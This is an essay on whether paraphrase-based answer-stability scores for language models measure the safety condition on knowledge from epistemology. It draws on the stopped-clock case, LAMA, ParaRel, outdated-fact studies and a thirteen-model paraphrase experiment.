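# Do answer-stability scores measure the safety condition on knowledge?

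## The safety condition and answer-stability scores

The safety condition, a proposed requirement in epistemology, says that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. Its foremost defenders are Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard. Researchers who test language models use answer-stability scores, which appear to measure the same thing. They ask a model one question in many wordings and compute a score, which can be any number that measures how consistent the answers are. A model that answers "Canberra" to every wording of a question about Australia's capital seems to run little risk of error. Whether this shows that the model knows the answer depends on what "could not easily have been wrong" requires and on what the scores measure.

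### A true belief that falls short of knowledge

Most philosophers hold that knowing something takes more than being right about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* includes an example that Alvin Goldman published in 1986. Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which reads 38°C and happens to be correct. Her belief is true, and she has a reason for it, since people normally use a thermometer to find out their temperature. But she does not know her temperature, because the thermometer could easily have read 38°C when her temperature was 37°C, and she would still have believed it. Edmund Gettier had made the general point in 1963 that a justified belief can be true by luck.

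The safety condition explains the luck by looking at what happens in situations near the actual one:

K(p) → for every close case c: if B(p, c), then T(p, c)

Here K(p) means that someone knows p on a certain basis, B(p, c) means that in case c they believe p on that same basis, and T(p, c) means that p is true in c. A basis is the method or process by which a person forms a belief. A close case is a situation similar enough to the actual one that an error there counts against knowledge here. The condition is that someone who knows p does not believe p falsely on the same basis in any close case. Mary fails this condition because the evening at 37 is a close case.

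Sosa's version says that a belief is safe if one would not easily hold it without its being true. He also wrote it as a counterfactual, B(p) □→ p, or "if S were to believe p, p would be true". There is a technical trap in that form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals the actual world is always the one closest to itself, so every true belief would pass the test, Mary's included. Sosa intended something stronger, roughly that p is true in all nearby worlds where S believes it. According to Comesaña, in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, Sosa added the reference to a basis for the same reason that Nozick had added one to an earlier condition: an error that someone would make by quite different means should not spoil a belief they formed well. (Sosa later stopped treating safety as a requirement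 on knowledge.)

On Williamson's formula, someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Pritchard's 2005 formula, as quoted in *Knowledge Under Threat* (Bogardus 2012), requires the belief to be true in "nearly all, if not all" nearby worlds where the believer forms it in the same way. Pritchard therefore allows a few errors in the more distant of these worlds (weak safety), while Williamson allows none (strong safety). Both count errors about neighbouring propositions (global safety), whereas Sosa counts only errors about the believed proposition itself (local safety).

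Under all three, a belief can be safe even if the person might easily have formed no belief. Suppose a woman sees a car coming down the road and believes that a car is coming. She might easily have turned her head to watch a squirrel and formed no belief about the car, but that possibility doesn't make her actual belief less safe.

Safety is easy to confuse with the sensitivity condition, which Robert Nozick proposed in 1981: a person knows p only if, were p false, they would not believe it, or ¬p □→ ¬B(p). This looks like the contrapositive of Sosa's counterfactual, but a counterfactual can be true when its contrapositive is false. In Lewis's example, Olga would still have gone to the party if Boris had gone, but it is false that Boris would have stayed away if Olga had, since he would have been even happier to go. Suppose that in the nearest situation where Mary's temperature is not 38°C,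 her son distracts her and she forms no belief. Her belief is then sensitive but still unsafe, because in some other close case she reads the thermometer and gets it wrong. A belief can also be safe without being sensitive. George lives in a world without deceiving demons and safely believes that no demon is deceiving him, but if one were, he would believe the same thing. Sensitivity therefore gives the result that George knows he has hands but does not know that he is not the handless victim of a demon. Keith DeRose called such combinations "abominable", and they are the main reason most epistemologists now reject sensitivity.

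### How a stability score is made

A stability score summarizes a model's separate answers to k variants of one question, where a variant is one wording, format or repeated run of the question. A human or automatic grader marks the k answers, and a rule combines the marks into one number. Averaging these numbers over many questions gives the model's overall score.

Everything hangs on what the grader marks. Pure consistency records whether the answers agree with one another, and for that the grader needs no answer key. Robust accuracy records whether the answers are all true. The usual consistency formula, which appears in *UniArk* (2024), a paper on extracting facts from language models, works on pairs. With k variants there are k(k−1)/2 pairs of answers, and

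consistency = agreeing pairs ÷ [k(k−1)/2]

The common robust measure is all-variants accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every variant. Take five wordings of the question about Australia's capital, which make ten pairs, and four imaginary models:

| The five answers | Agreeing pairs | Consistency | True answers | True in every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra five times | 10 | 1.0 | 5 | yes |
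| Canberra four times, Sydney once | 6 | 0.6 | 4 | no |
| Canberra once, Sydney four times | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | no |
| Sydney five times | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | no |

The model that always answers "Sydney" makes a stable error, meaning a false answer in every variant. Its consistency is perfect, so it scores higher than the model that is right four times out of five. The two middle models tie on consistency, although one is mostly right and the other mostly wrong. All-variants accuracy is also coarse, since it gives the last three models the same score of zero.

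The score depends on which pairs of answers are compared. *UniArk* also defines a "raw" consistency, which compares each paraphrase only with the original wording. For the model that answers Canberra four times and Sydney once, this score is 0.75 if Sydney is the answer to one of the four paraphrases, because the other three match the original, but 0 if Sydney is the answer to the original wording, because no paraphrase matches it. Both formulas ignore whether the answers are correct, so *UniArk* adds a measure that counts agreement only among factually correct predictions.

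### From one fill-in sentence to every paraphrase

The first large test of what language models know, LAMA, used a single wording per fact. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, took facts from databases and turned each into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". They defined a model as knowing a fact if it fills the gap correctly. The best model they tried, Google's BERT-large, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the facts in their largest collection, on average over 41 relations such as birthplace or official language. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) credits LAMA with pioneering the field of knowledge probing.

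Petroni and colleagues knew that wording mattered. For some relations they had found both better and worse sentences than the one they used, so they argued that their figures were a lower bound on what the models knew. They compared the models with an ordinary database, where a user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing if the fact is stored under "works-for", even though the database contains it. They also ran a small trial with ten Wikipedia sentences per fact. The rank of the correct word varied least for the two BERT models and for a version of ELMo trained on Wikipedia, but these were also the models most likely to have been trained on those sentences. They also warned that BERT-large might succeed by relying on words that often occur together, without understanding the sentences.

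The lower-bound argument treats knowledge as stored information, so once one wording retrieves a fact, failure with another wording doesn't count against knowing it. A defender of safety would say that a wrong answer to the second wording may be the kind of nearby error that makes the first answer lucky. The database comparison also overlooks that BERT gives some other word when a wording fails, whereas a database queried under the wrong label returns nothing, just as the woman watching the squirrel believes nothing about the car.

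In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured how often models give the same answer when a question is reworded. They built a set of paraphrases called ParaRel, which has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 patterns per relation. They gave the models a list of possible answers for each relation, so a question about a birthplace could only be answered with a place, and measured consistency on the 31 relations where a subject has one correct object. When the pattern was "was born in", BERT-large correctly chose Amsterdam as the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw. It chose Madagascar when the pattern was "is native to" and Luxembourg for a third pattern.

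Overall, BERT-large answered 48.1% of the questions correctly in LAMA's original wording, and 61.1% of its pairs of answers agreed. Its all-variants accuracy, the share of facts it got right in every wording, was 29.5%. So nearly 19% of the facts counted as known under LAMA's definition even though the model got them wrong under some paraphrase. If a fact counts as known whenever at least one wording works, as the storage picture suggests, the share rises to 65.7%. The model therefore "knows" between under a third and about two thirds of the facts, depending on how many wordings have to succeed. These figures come from an early generation of models, which filled in blanks and could not decline to answer, and they are no guide to current models.

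Consistency carried some information about truth. BERT-large's consistency was 65.2% on facts where at least one pattern produced the right answer and 48.1% on facts where none did. But Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that gives the most common answer for each relation whatever the subject, and it scored 100% on consistency and 23.1% on accuracy. They also trained the smaller BERT-base to give matching predictions across paraphrases, without the ordinary word-prediction training. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, while accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9% and all-variants accuracy from 27.3% to 9.1%. Agreement across paraphrases may therefore be a fair sign of knowledge when it arises from ordinary training, but little evidence of it when someone has trained the model to agree.

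After ParaRel, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked in *Defining Knowledge* whether a model must get every paraphrase of a fact right before we can say it knows the fact. They adapted five definitions of knowledge from epistemology to language models and surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated an informal version of each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement, and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

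| Definition, and the philosopher cited | What it takes for a model to know p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | p is true, and the model believes p, all that follows from p, and nothing that implies its denial | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justification (Nozick) | p is true, and the model believes p and can give some rationale for it | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
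| Sui generis (Williamson) | the model's "knowledge bank" includes p | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue (Zagzebski) | p is true, and the model believes p out of truthfulness alone | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction (Austin) | the true-belief definition probably holds for p and for relevant propositions that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

None of the five definitions contains a condition on close cases. This is a little surprising, since the first column names Nozick, who proposed the sensitivity condition, and Williamson, a leading defender of safety, but Fierro and colleagues cite both for other ideas. The true-belief definition comes closest to requiring stability. A paraphrase of p follows from p, so a model that affirms one and denies the other fails the definition. But the definition requires more than agreement between paraphrases, because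 everything the model believes must be coherent. Fierro and colleagues tried it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, which answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. By the true-belief definition, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, but by the justification and prediction definitions it does. This result did not depend on rewording any question. Coherence also does not rule out luck, since Mary, with her bad thermometer, could believe everything that follows from a temperature of 38°C without contradicting herself.

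The survey found no consensus on whether language models had knowledge. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes; among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Asked whether such models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The survey cannot show how much support a safety condition would have had, because nobody was proposing one.

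### Translating safety into a test

To read a stability score as a measure of safety, one has to match the terms of the condition with parts of the test:

| Safety condition | Stability test |
|---|---|
| actual case | the question as first asked |
| close case | variant |
| belief that p | answer stating p |
| false belief | false answer |
| basis | whatever produces the answer |
| no false belief in any close case | no false answer in any variant |

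Pure consistency does not measure safety, because it ignores whether the answers are false. Robust accuracy is a more serious candidate, though each of the main substitutions it makes for parts of the safety condition is open to dispute.

ParaRel's annotators agreed in 95.5% of their judgements that the patterns were paraphrases, which is good evidence that the variants mean the same but does not show that they are close cases. A stilted wording that no user would type may mean the same as the ordinary one and still be a remote possibility, and many close cases may involve no rewording at all. Williamson holds that one may need to decide whether a person knows before one can tell whether a case of error is similar enough to matter. Bogardus points out that this makes counterexamples to Williamson's condition impossible. It also means that the condition cannot guide the design of a test, because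 whoever builds a test has to fix the variants before seeing the answers. The translation therefore suits the non-circular versions of safety, such as Pritchard's. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, also insists that safety is "modal, not probabilistic, in structure". On his view, safety depends on whether error occurs in any close case, so a score of 0.9 does not show whether the condition is met unless we also know whether the remaining tenth includes a false answer in a close case.

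Philosophers can describe the basis of a belief broadly ("vision") or finely ("vision of large objects, at close range, in good light"), and they have no agreed rule for how fine the description should be, a difficulty known as the generality problem. Williamson describes bases very finely and treats seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf as different bases. A language model uses the same weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour, to answer every variant, so on a broad description all its answers have the same basis. But if "was born in" triggers one learned association and "is native to" another, then on a fine description BERT-large answered "Amsterdam" and "Madagascar" on different bases, and the second answer might not count against the first. A fine enough description can excuse every flip. Williamson's condition limits this excuse because it also counts errors on similar bases,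 but people can then dispute which bases are similar. The translation uses the broad description and holds the model, its instructions and its settings fixed.

The remaining question is whether the model's answers express beliefs. The working assumption is that they do, so a model that answers "Madagascar" believes, in that variant, that Pauw was born in Madagascar. Fierro and colleagues define belief a little differently, as high confidence in a proposition relative to its rivals. A model can answer without such confidence, since if it is forced to pick from a list, it will pick something even when no option stands out. A person who named three birthplaces for the same man within a minute would more likely strike us as guessing than as holding three beliefs in turn. If the model's answers are guesses, a wrong answer is not a false belief, and the safety condition doesn't apply to it. A correct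 answer would not be knowledge either, simply because the model doesn't believe it.

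## The stopped clock and the coin toss: what rewording a question leaves untested

Suppose that a model's answers are beliefs and that it gives the same true answer to every variant of a question. That is the best possible result on a stability test. But in 1948, half a century before the safety condition was proposed, Bertrand Russell described a true belief that wasn't knowledge, even though it had the same kind of stability behind it.

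### Looking again at a stopped clock

A man sees a clock that shows noon and believes it is noon. He is right, but he doesn't know that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. OpenStax's *Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, introduces the case with the saying that even a broken clock is right twice a day. Cambridge University Press' *Knowing What Knowing Is* (2018) uses 9:12 instead of noon, and the less round time makes the luck easier to see.

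Suppose the man now checks his reading. He looks again, wipes his glasses, views the dial from another angle and asks a friend to read it. If he does this quickly, he gets noon every time, and noon is correct. His answer is perfectly stable, but he is no closer to knowing the time. He would have to look again at ten past to find out that the clock has stopped.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the man who looks at the stopped clock at noon doesn't know the time under any of the three versions of the safety condition. For Williamson and Sosa, this is because he could easily have looked a few minutes earlier or later and falsely believed that it was noon. For Pritchard, the encyclopedia's reason is that the clock could easily have stopped a little sooner or later. Strictly speaking, a man who looked at that clock at noon would believe that it was, for example, 11:57, which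 is a false belief in a different proposition, and only global safety counts such an error. The distinction hardly matters with clocks, because both kinds of error could easily happen, but a test of a language model can include one kind and leave out the other.

### When a model's clock stops

A language model's weights stop changing when its training ends, so it gets no newer information unless it can look things up. In early March 2025, a model with no web access and training data ending in 2023 answers "Francis" when asked who the Pope is. It gives the same answer when asked who leads the Catholic Church or who the Bishop of Rome is, and all three answers are true. But Francis was 88 and in hospital with pneumonia, and if he had died in February, the model would still have answered "Francis".

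A case in which Francis is already dead may be close even though its history differs from the actual one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that supports this. Sally walks into a showroom and sees red shoes under red lights. She doesn't know that the shoes are red if the owner could easily have put out white ones, even though he would have had to do that before she arrived. If close cases had to share the entire actual past, many true beliefs about the present would be safe for no good reason.

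RNZ (2025) reported that after Pope Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all still told Finnish or Dutch broadcasters that Francis was pope. DW was told that Olaf Scholz was German Chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. Both examples come from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked four assistants questions about the news. Outdated information was among the most common faults in some 3,000 responses. These assistants can search the web, so not all of these errors came from memory.

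Errors like these are only part of the problem. A model that gives an outdated answer also gives others on the same basis that happen to still be true, and nobody reports those. To study both kinds of answer, we need facts that changed and facts that could have changed but didn't.

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 and replaced its 10,035 wards, the lowest administrative units, with 3,321. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) turned the official tables into nearly 8,000 questions and used the few places the reform had left unchanged as a control. Seven small models that had not learned of the reform answered from memory. Where neither the ward nor its province had changed, they were right 73–91% of the time. Where both had changed, they were right 0–1% of the time, and 88–95% of their answers came from the old map. The models had apparently used the old map everywhere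 and were right where it still applied. Someone who saw only the answers about unchanged places might have concluded that the models knew Vietnamese geography fairly well. Phan and Nguyen warn that even this conclusion would be generous, because those questions include the name of the unit they ask about, and a model can score by repeating it.

The comparison is between different wards, so it doesn't strictly show what the models would have answered about an unchanged ward if the reform had changed it. But the models had no part in the decision, which came after they had learned the old map, and it is hard to see why they would have updated that ward when they updated almost none of the wards that did change.

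Larger and newer models did better, though less than one might expect. At least 20 of the 67 models that Phan and Nguyen tested showed knowledge of the reform by usually naming a ward's new province when the question mentioned the reorganization. When the question gave an old address without mentioning the reorganization, 14 of those 20 answered with only the new province at most 11% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 52% of the time. A literal reading of the question may explain part of these low rates, since an address that includes an abolished district invites an answer from the old map. Phan and Nguyen's follow-up tests suggest this explanation for Opus 5.5 but not for DeepSeek's model.

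Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested whether a stability score can pick out the facts on which a model is out of date. They asked six open models about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners, and scored the answers with semantic entropy, a method that collects several answers to one question (ten here), groups them by meaning and measures how widely they scatter. A question whose answer had changed since training scored higher than one whose answer hadn't 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Their explanation is that a model keeps retrieving the same outdated name, so its answers are "perfectly self-consistent". Taken literally, that is too strong, because by their own figures the models were on average less certain when they gave an outdated name than when they gave a correct one. But 31% of the outdated answers were given with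 more confidence than the typical correct answer.

One of those outdated answers came from Llama-2, which named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had lost that job before the model's training data ended. A model's answers can evidently lag behind its own training data, and by different amounts on different subjects. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the latest Summer Olympics, to work out which year each model's answers implied, and no model's answers all implied the same year. A model is therefore more like a room full of clocks that stopped at different times than a single stopped clock. How often each clock is still right depends on how fast its subject changes. In *EvoWiki* (2024), two older models answered about 30% of questions correctly when the fact had stayed the same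 and 6–7% when it had changed.

### Why no rewording can expose a stopped clock

Let p be the answer a model gives to the question as first asked, and suppose p is true.

1. The tester puts all the variants to the model at about the same time, and rewording a question doesn't alter the world. So p is as true in the last variant as it was in the first.
2. In each variant the model either gives p again or gives some other reply. If it gives p, it believes something true. If it gives another reply, it isn't expressing a belief that p.
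3. So no variant contains a false belief that p, whatever the model answers.
4. Local safety fails only if some close case contains a false belief that p. A rewording test therefore cannot turn up a failure of local safety.

Rewording a question keeps T(p, c) true throughout, so local safety holds automatically, even for a model whose answers vary widely. BERT-large placed Adriaan Pauw's birth in Amsterdam under one wording and in Madagascar under another. The second answer was a false belief that he was born in Madagascar, not a false belief that he was born in Amsterdam, so on Sosa's formula it does not affect whether the Amsterdam belief is safe.

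A flip from "Amsterdam" to a false answer such as "Madagascar" produces a false belief in a rival proposition, q, and only global safety counts it. This holds even if anyone who says "Madagascar" thereby denies "Amsterdam", because the false belief is then in not-p, which is also a different proposition from p.

The stopped clock is the reverse case, in which the belief stays the same while the fact changes. Williamson's example is a person who looks at a tree and judges its height to the inch. If they believe that the tree is i inches tall, they don't know it even if they are right, because they could easily have believed the same of a tree one inch taller. To test for that weakness, one would have to show them a taller tree, rather than ask for the height and then for the distance from root to crown.

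Some rewordings do bring out a second, newer answer. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on 8,746 changes of office for cases where a model favoured the old holder although it could produce the new one. Such conflicts made up 4–10% of the changes for which the new name was recoverable. Opening the question with a date restored the new name in 61–81% of them. In the Vietnamese test, when the question left out the old province, an empty filler phrase at the start made little difference, whereas "currently" worked as well as a date for three of the Claude models. When the question named the old province, the filler alone led Claude Opus 5.5 to put the new province first in 92% of answers, up from 65%, so part of the effect there had nothing to do with time. A tester who includes dated wordings may therefore catch a model that holds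 both the old fact and the new one. But the model is still switching to a rival answer, which it can do only if it has the newer fact. The model that answered "Francis" in March 2025 had no newer answer to switch to, because none existed yet.

### Two sums and a coin

A defender of stability scores could give up on local safety and read the scores as a measure of global safety. There is a good reason to make that move anyway, and it has nothing to do with machines. Suppose someone has no calculator and tosses a coin to decide which of two sums to believe:

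42 × 17 = 714

32 ÷ 0.67 = 40

The coin picks the first, which is true. The second is false, since the quotient is nearly 48. Nobody would say that this person knows that 42 × 17 = 714. But a true sum is true in every possible case, close or remote, so they could not believe it falsely, and their belief meets the condition of local safety. They still had an even chance of being wrong, because the coin could have picked the other sum.

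Williamson and Pritchard therefore count errors about other propositions. Williamson's formula, put into the same notation with b for the basis, is:

K(p) on basis b → for every close case c, every proposition p* close to p and every basis b* close to b: if B(p*, c) on basis b*, then T(p*, c)

The coin-tosser fails this, because they could easily have come to believe the false sum on the same basis. Another of Williamson's formulations is broader and requires that a person have no false belief in any case similar enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. Pat's first card states that oranges are fruits and the second that America is a province of Australia. The two claims are unrelated, but the second belief still makes the first unsafe. Pritchard similarly extends his own condition to other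 propositions.

Local safety has the same trouble outside arithmetic. Jones drives through country full of fake barns and happens to stop in front of the only real one. If he believes that there is a barn in the field, his belief can fail the local safety condition, since he might easily have faced a field with a fake in it and believed the same thing. If he believes of this particular building that it is a barn, his belief meets the condition, because the building could hardly have been anything else and a mistake about a fake would be a mistake about a different object. Jones is equally lucky in both cases, so it would be odd if whether he knows depended on which of the two sentences he had in mind.

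Under global safety, flips do matter. If a model answers 714 to one wording of the multiplication and 704 to the next, the second answer is a false belief in a neighbouring proposition. It counts against the first answer unless the two rest on very different bases. Rewording tests therefore check some of what global safety requires.

Rewording the question doesn't detect the coin toss, though. Suppose the person tosses the coin once, gets 714 and memorizes it. Asked for 42 × 17, 17 × 42 and the product of forty-two and seventeen, they answer 714 each time. The answer is now stable and necessarily true, but they know it no better than they did when the coin landed. In the close case that counts against their knowing it, the toss went the other way, and the toss was over before the first question. Something similar might happen in a language model's training, for instance if the model learned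 one of two conflicting figures because the data happened to contain more copies of that page. The tester puts every variant to the same finished weights, so no variant tests what the model would have answered if training had gone differently. It is debatable whether another training run counts as a close case, but the example of Sally's showroom suggests that a case can be close even if its past is different.

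### Changing the problem instead of the wording

A memorized answer is easier to catch if the tester changes the problem so that the correct answer changes too. The best-known attempt is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, into templates and filled in new names and numbers. If Lena gives away 5 of her 12 marbles in the original, a variant might start her with 15, and a model that still answers 7 instead of 10 is repeating a memorized answer.

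Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that accuracy fell on the variants across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined this with 20 open models and a statistical method that allows for differences in question difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. They also found that the variants contained systematically larger numbers than the originals, contrary to the 2024 paper's claim. This second finding is more interesting for safety, because a model that can subtract 5 from 12 but slips on four-digit numbers has failed at a harder problem, which may not be a close case.

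The story about Lena is made up, so changing the number of her marbles changes no fact in the world. The belief at stake is presumably that 12 − 5 = 7, which is true in every case. A model that answers 7 to the new problem falsely believes that 15 − 5 = 7. That error is about a neighbouring proposition, so it bears on global safety. One could also describe the belief as "Lena has 7 marbles left", which is true in one story and false in the other, and then the same error would seem to bear on local safety. This ambiguity also arises in the case of Jones and his barn. On either description, the test can catch a model that repeats its old answer when the numbers change, which no paraphrase of the original problem could do.

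*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which starts from the same 100 problems, reports that changes of wording and format have little effect on the stronger models tested. If so, high scores on rewordings will soon distinguish very few models. The paper also discusses related tests, including GSM-IC, which inserts irrelevant sentences, and R-GSM, which reorders the premises. Neither change alters the right answer, so for present purposes both resemble rewordings. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes a problem's meaning, not just its names or numbers, and accuracy falls more as the meaning changes more, even when the calculation stays the same. This provides some evidence about neighbouring problems, but it also raises again the question of how much a problem can change before it no longer counts as a neighbour.

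| What the tester changes | Error it can catch | Safety it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| the wording, the order or irrelevant detail | a rival answer to the same question | global |
| the numbers in a problem | an old answer given to a new problem | global, or local if the belief is about the story |
| the meaning of a problem | failure on a neighbouring problem | global |
| the fact itself | an old answer that is no longer true | local and global |

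Researchers cannot change who is Pope to run an experiment, so the last row depends on natural experiments like the Vietnamese reform. Phan and Nguyen also gave their small models a passage that described the new map, and accuracy rose to between 71% and 98%. A model that reads the answer from a current document has a different basis for it than a model that recalls it, and that basis changes with the fact, as a working clock's reading changes with the time.

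### Whether stable truth is enough

A follower of Williamson might still defend the model that answers "Francis". Williamson describes bases so finely that they include circumstances the believer can't detect. On his view, someone who judges from their wedding rings that each of two people is married uses two different bases if one of them reliably wears the ring and the other doesn't. Perhaps recalling a fact that is still current and recalling one that has lapsed are also different bases, so that errors in recalling lapsed facts would not count against recalling current ones. But this defence would also imply that Russell's man knew it was noon, because reading a clock that stopped at the right time would be a different basis from reading one that stopped at the wrong time.

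The rings do support the more modest claim that some facts are more stable than others. Canberra would stop being Australia's capital next year only after an upheaval that nobody has reason to expect, and Williamson allows that a case may be distant because it goes against a trend. A model that learned "Canberra" from good sources in 2023 may therefore well believe it safely in 2025, even though its weights are frozen. Its beliefs about who coached a football club, or who was Pope in March 2025, are less likely to be safe because those facts could easily have changed.

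So a stable, true answer is not necessarily safe, either locally or globally. Safety also depends on how the model arrived at the answer and how easily the fact could have been otherwise. A stability score measures neither, so "Canberra" and "Francis" could both have scored 1.0 in March 2025.

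## Thirteen models under paraphrase: false answers, abstentions and correct rewordings

Stable answers can be unsafe, as "Francis" was. Conversely, a change of answer isn't always a mistake. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about the exact birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, which is June 24, 1896. Suppose a model answers correctly and then gets the same question in different words. It might now give a false answer ("25 June 1897"), abstain by saying it doesn't know, or give the correct date in another format ("24/6/1896"). Safety concerns false belief, so a score that treats these three changes alike will get some of them wrong.

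### How the test worked

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks and put them to 13 models, all since superseded. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA are factual benchmarks, while GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematical. SimpleQA, built at OpenAI (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*), has short questions with a single indisputable answer. Its makers looked at GPT-4's replies when choosing questions, to make the benchmark hard. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. The samples ranged from 152 questions for MATH-500 to 1,129 for SimpleQA. Nine of the models were open ones from the Llama and Qwen families, and four came from OpenAI: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

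GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, guided each time by a random hint about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or about tone, such as "formal" or "inquisitive". Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the paraphrase and the original meant the same, and a second model checked that each followed from the other. Five people compared about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 97% of those from SimpleQA and 92% of those from GSM8K, the lowest rate among the four datasets. An average of 8.4 paraphrases per GSM8K question passed the filters.

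A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on two runs. Faghih and colleagues removed this randomness by using deterministic decoding. Any change in an answer therefore came from the change in wording.

Four models graded each answer to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade stood only if at least three of them agreed, including both OpenAI graders. This rule is probably why the SimpleQA figures for GPT-4o cover 1,046 questions instead of 1,129.

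From the grades Faghih and colleagues computed the following scores, where N is the number of questions and the original wording counts as one of the variants:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| original accuracy | questions correct as first worded ÷ N |
| average accuracy | the mean, over all questions, of correct variants ÷ variants |
| majority accuracy | questions whose most frequent grade is "correct" ÷ N |
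| mismatch rate | questions whose original grade differs from their most frequent grade ÷ N |
| flip rate (loss) | of the questions correct as first worded, the share not correct by majority |
| flip rate (gain) | of the questions not correct as first worded, the share correct by majority |
| non-determinism rate | questions with at least two different grades ÷ N |
| best-case accuracy | questions correct in at least one variant ÷ N |
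| all-variants accuracy | questions correct in every variant ÷ N |

They call the distance between the last two the "reliability gap", on the view that one correct variant is strong evidence that the model has the knowledge somewhere. They also measured how far the grades of a single question scatter. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the shares of its variants that receive each grade, then

pairwise mismatch = 1 − (P₁² + P₂² + P₃²)

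which is the chance that two variants drawn at random have different grades. Two further measures of the same scatter are the share of the most frequent grade and the entropy, −Σ P log P, divided by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases.

Average accuracy usually stayed within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording and never differed by more than 7.3. Grades on individual questions changed much more. Qwen3-1.7B had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA by majority as on the original wording because gains and losses cancelled out, but 23% of its questions changed grade.

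Larger models were steadier, and so, on average over the four benchmarks, were models that reasoned step by step before answering. SimpleQA is an exception to the second finding. There, four of the six Qwen3 models had a higher mismatch rate with reasoning switched on, perhaps because reasoning can recover a sum but not a forgotten birth date. (The mathematical results need some care, since the paper gives two sets of all-variants figures for them. GPT-4o's score on GSM8K is 68.8% in one table and 86.0% in another. For SimpleQA the tables agree.)

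### Where GPT-4o's correct answers went

These are the SimpleQA results for three of the OpenAI models, in percent. The second row for each model is the average across wordings.

| Model | Wording | Correct | False | Abstained | Correct in every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | original | 19.8 | 24.4 | 55.8 | |
| | reworded | 17.4 | 19.1 | 63.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | original | 38.3 | 50.0 | 11.7 | |
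| | reworded | 37.4 | 48.7 | 13.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | original | 15.7 | 79.9 | 4.4 | |
| | reworded | 15.2 | 79.5 | 5.3 | 8.4 |

GPT-4o became more cautious under paraphrase but was no less accurate when it did answer. It answered 19.8% of the questions correctly in the original wording but only 7.6% correctly in every wording, so it lost more than three fifths of its correct answers. This loss resembles the fragility that safety theorists worry about, but its false answers also fell across the rewordings, from 24.4% to 19.1%, while abstentions rose from 55.8% to 63.6%. Of the answers it gave, about 45% were correct in the original wording and about 48% across the rewordings.

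GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini seldom abstained, and rewording barely changed that. Their share of correct answers fell from 38.3% to 25.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 15.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Presumably most of the correct answers they lost became false answers, while most of those GPT-4o lost became abstentions.

That may well be true, but we can't infer it from the totals. Out of every 1,000 answers, GPT-4o gave 24 fewer correct ones after rewording, 53 fewer false ones and 77 more abstentions. These totals would result if 24 correct answers and 53 false answers became abstentions, in which case no correct answer became false. They would also result if 24 correct answers became false and 77 false answers became abstentions.

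Even GPT-4.1-mini's totals don't settle the matter. Only 5.3% of its replies were abstentions, but a question with even one abstention doesn't count as correct in all-variants accuracy. If each question had nine variants, the abstentions could in principle be spread over nearly half of the questions, far more than the 7% that the model lost. This is unlikely, because the model gave fifteen false answers for every abstention, but only the separate grades could rule it out.

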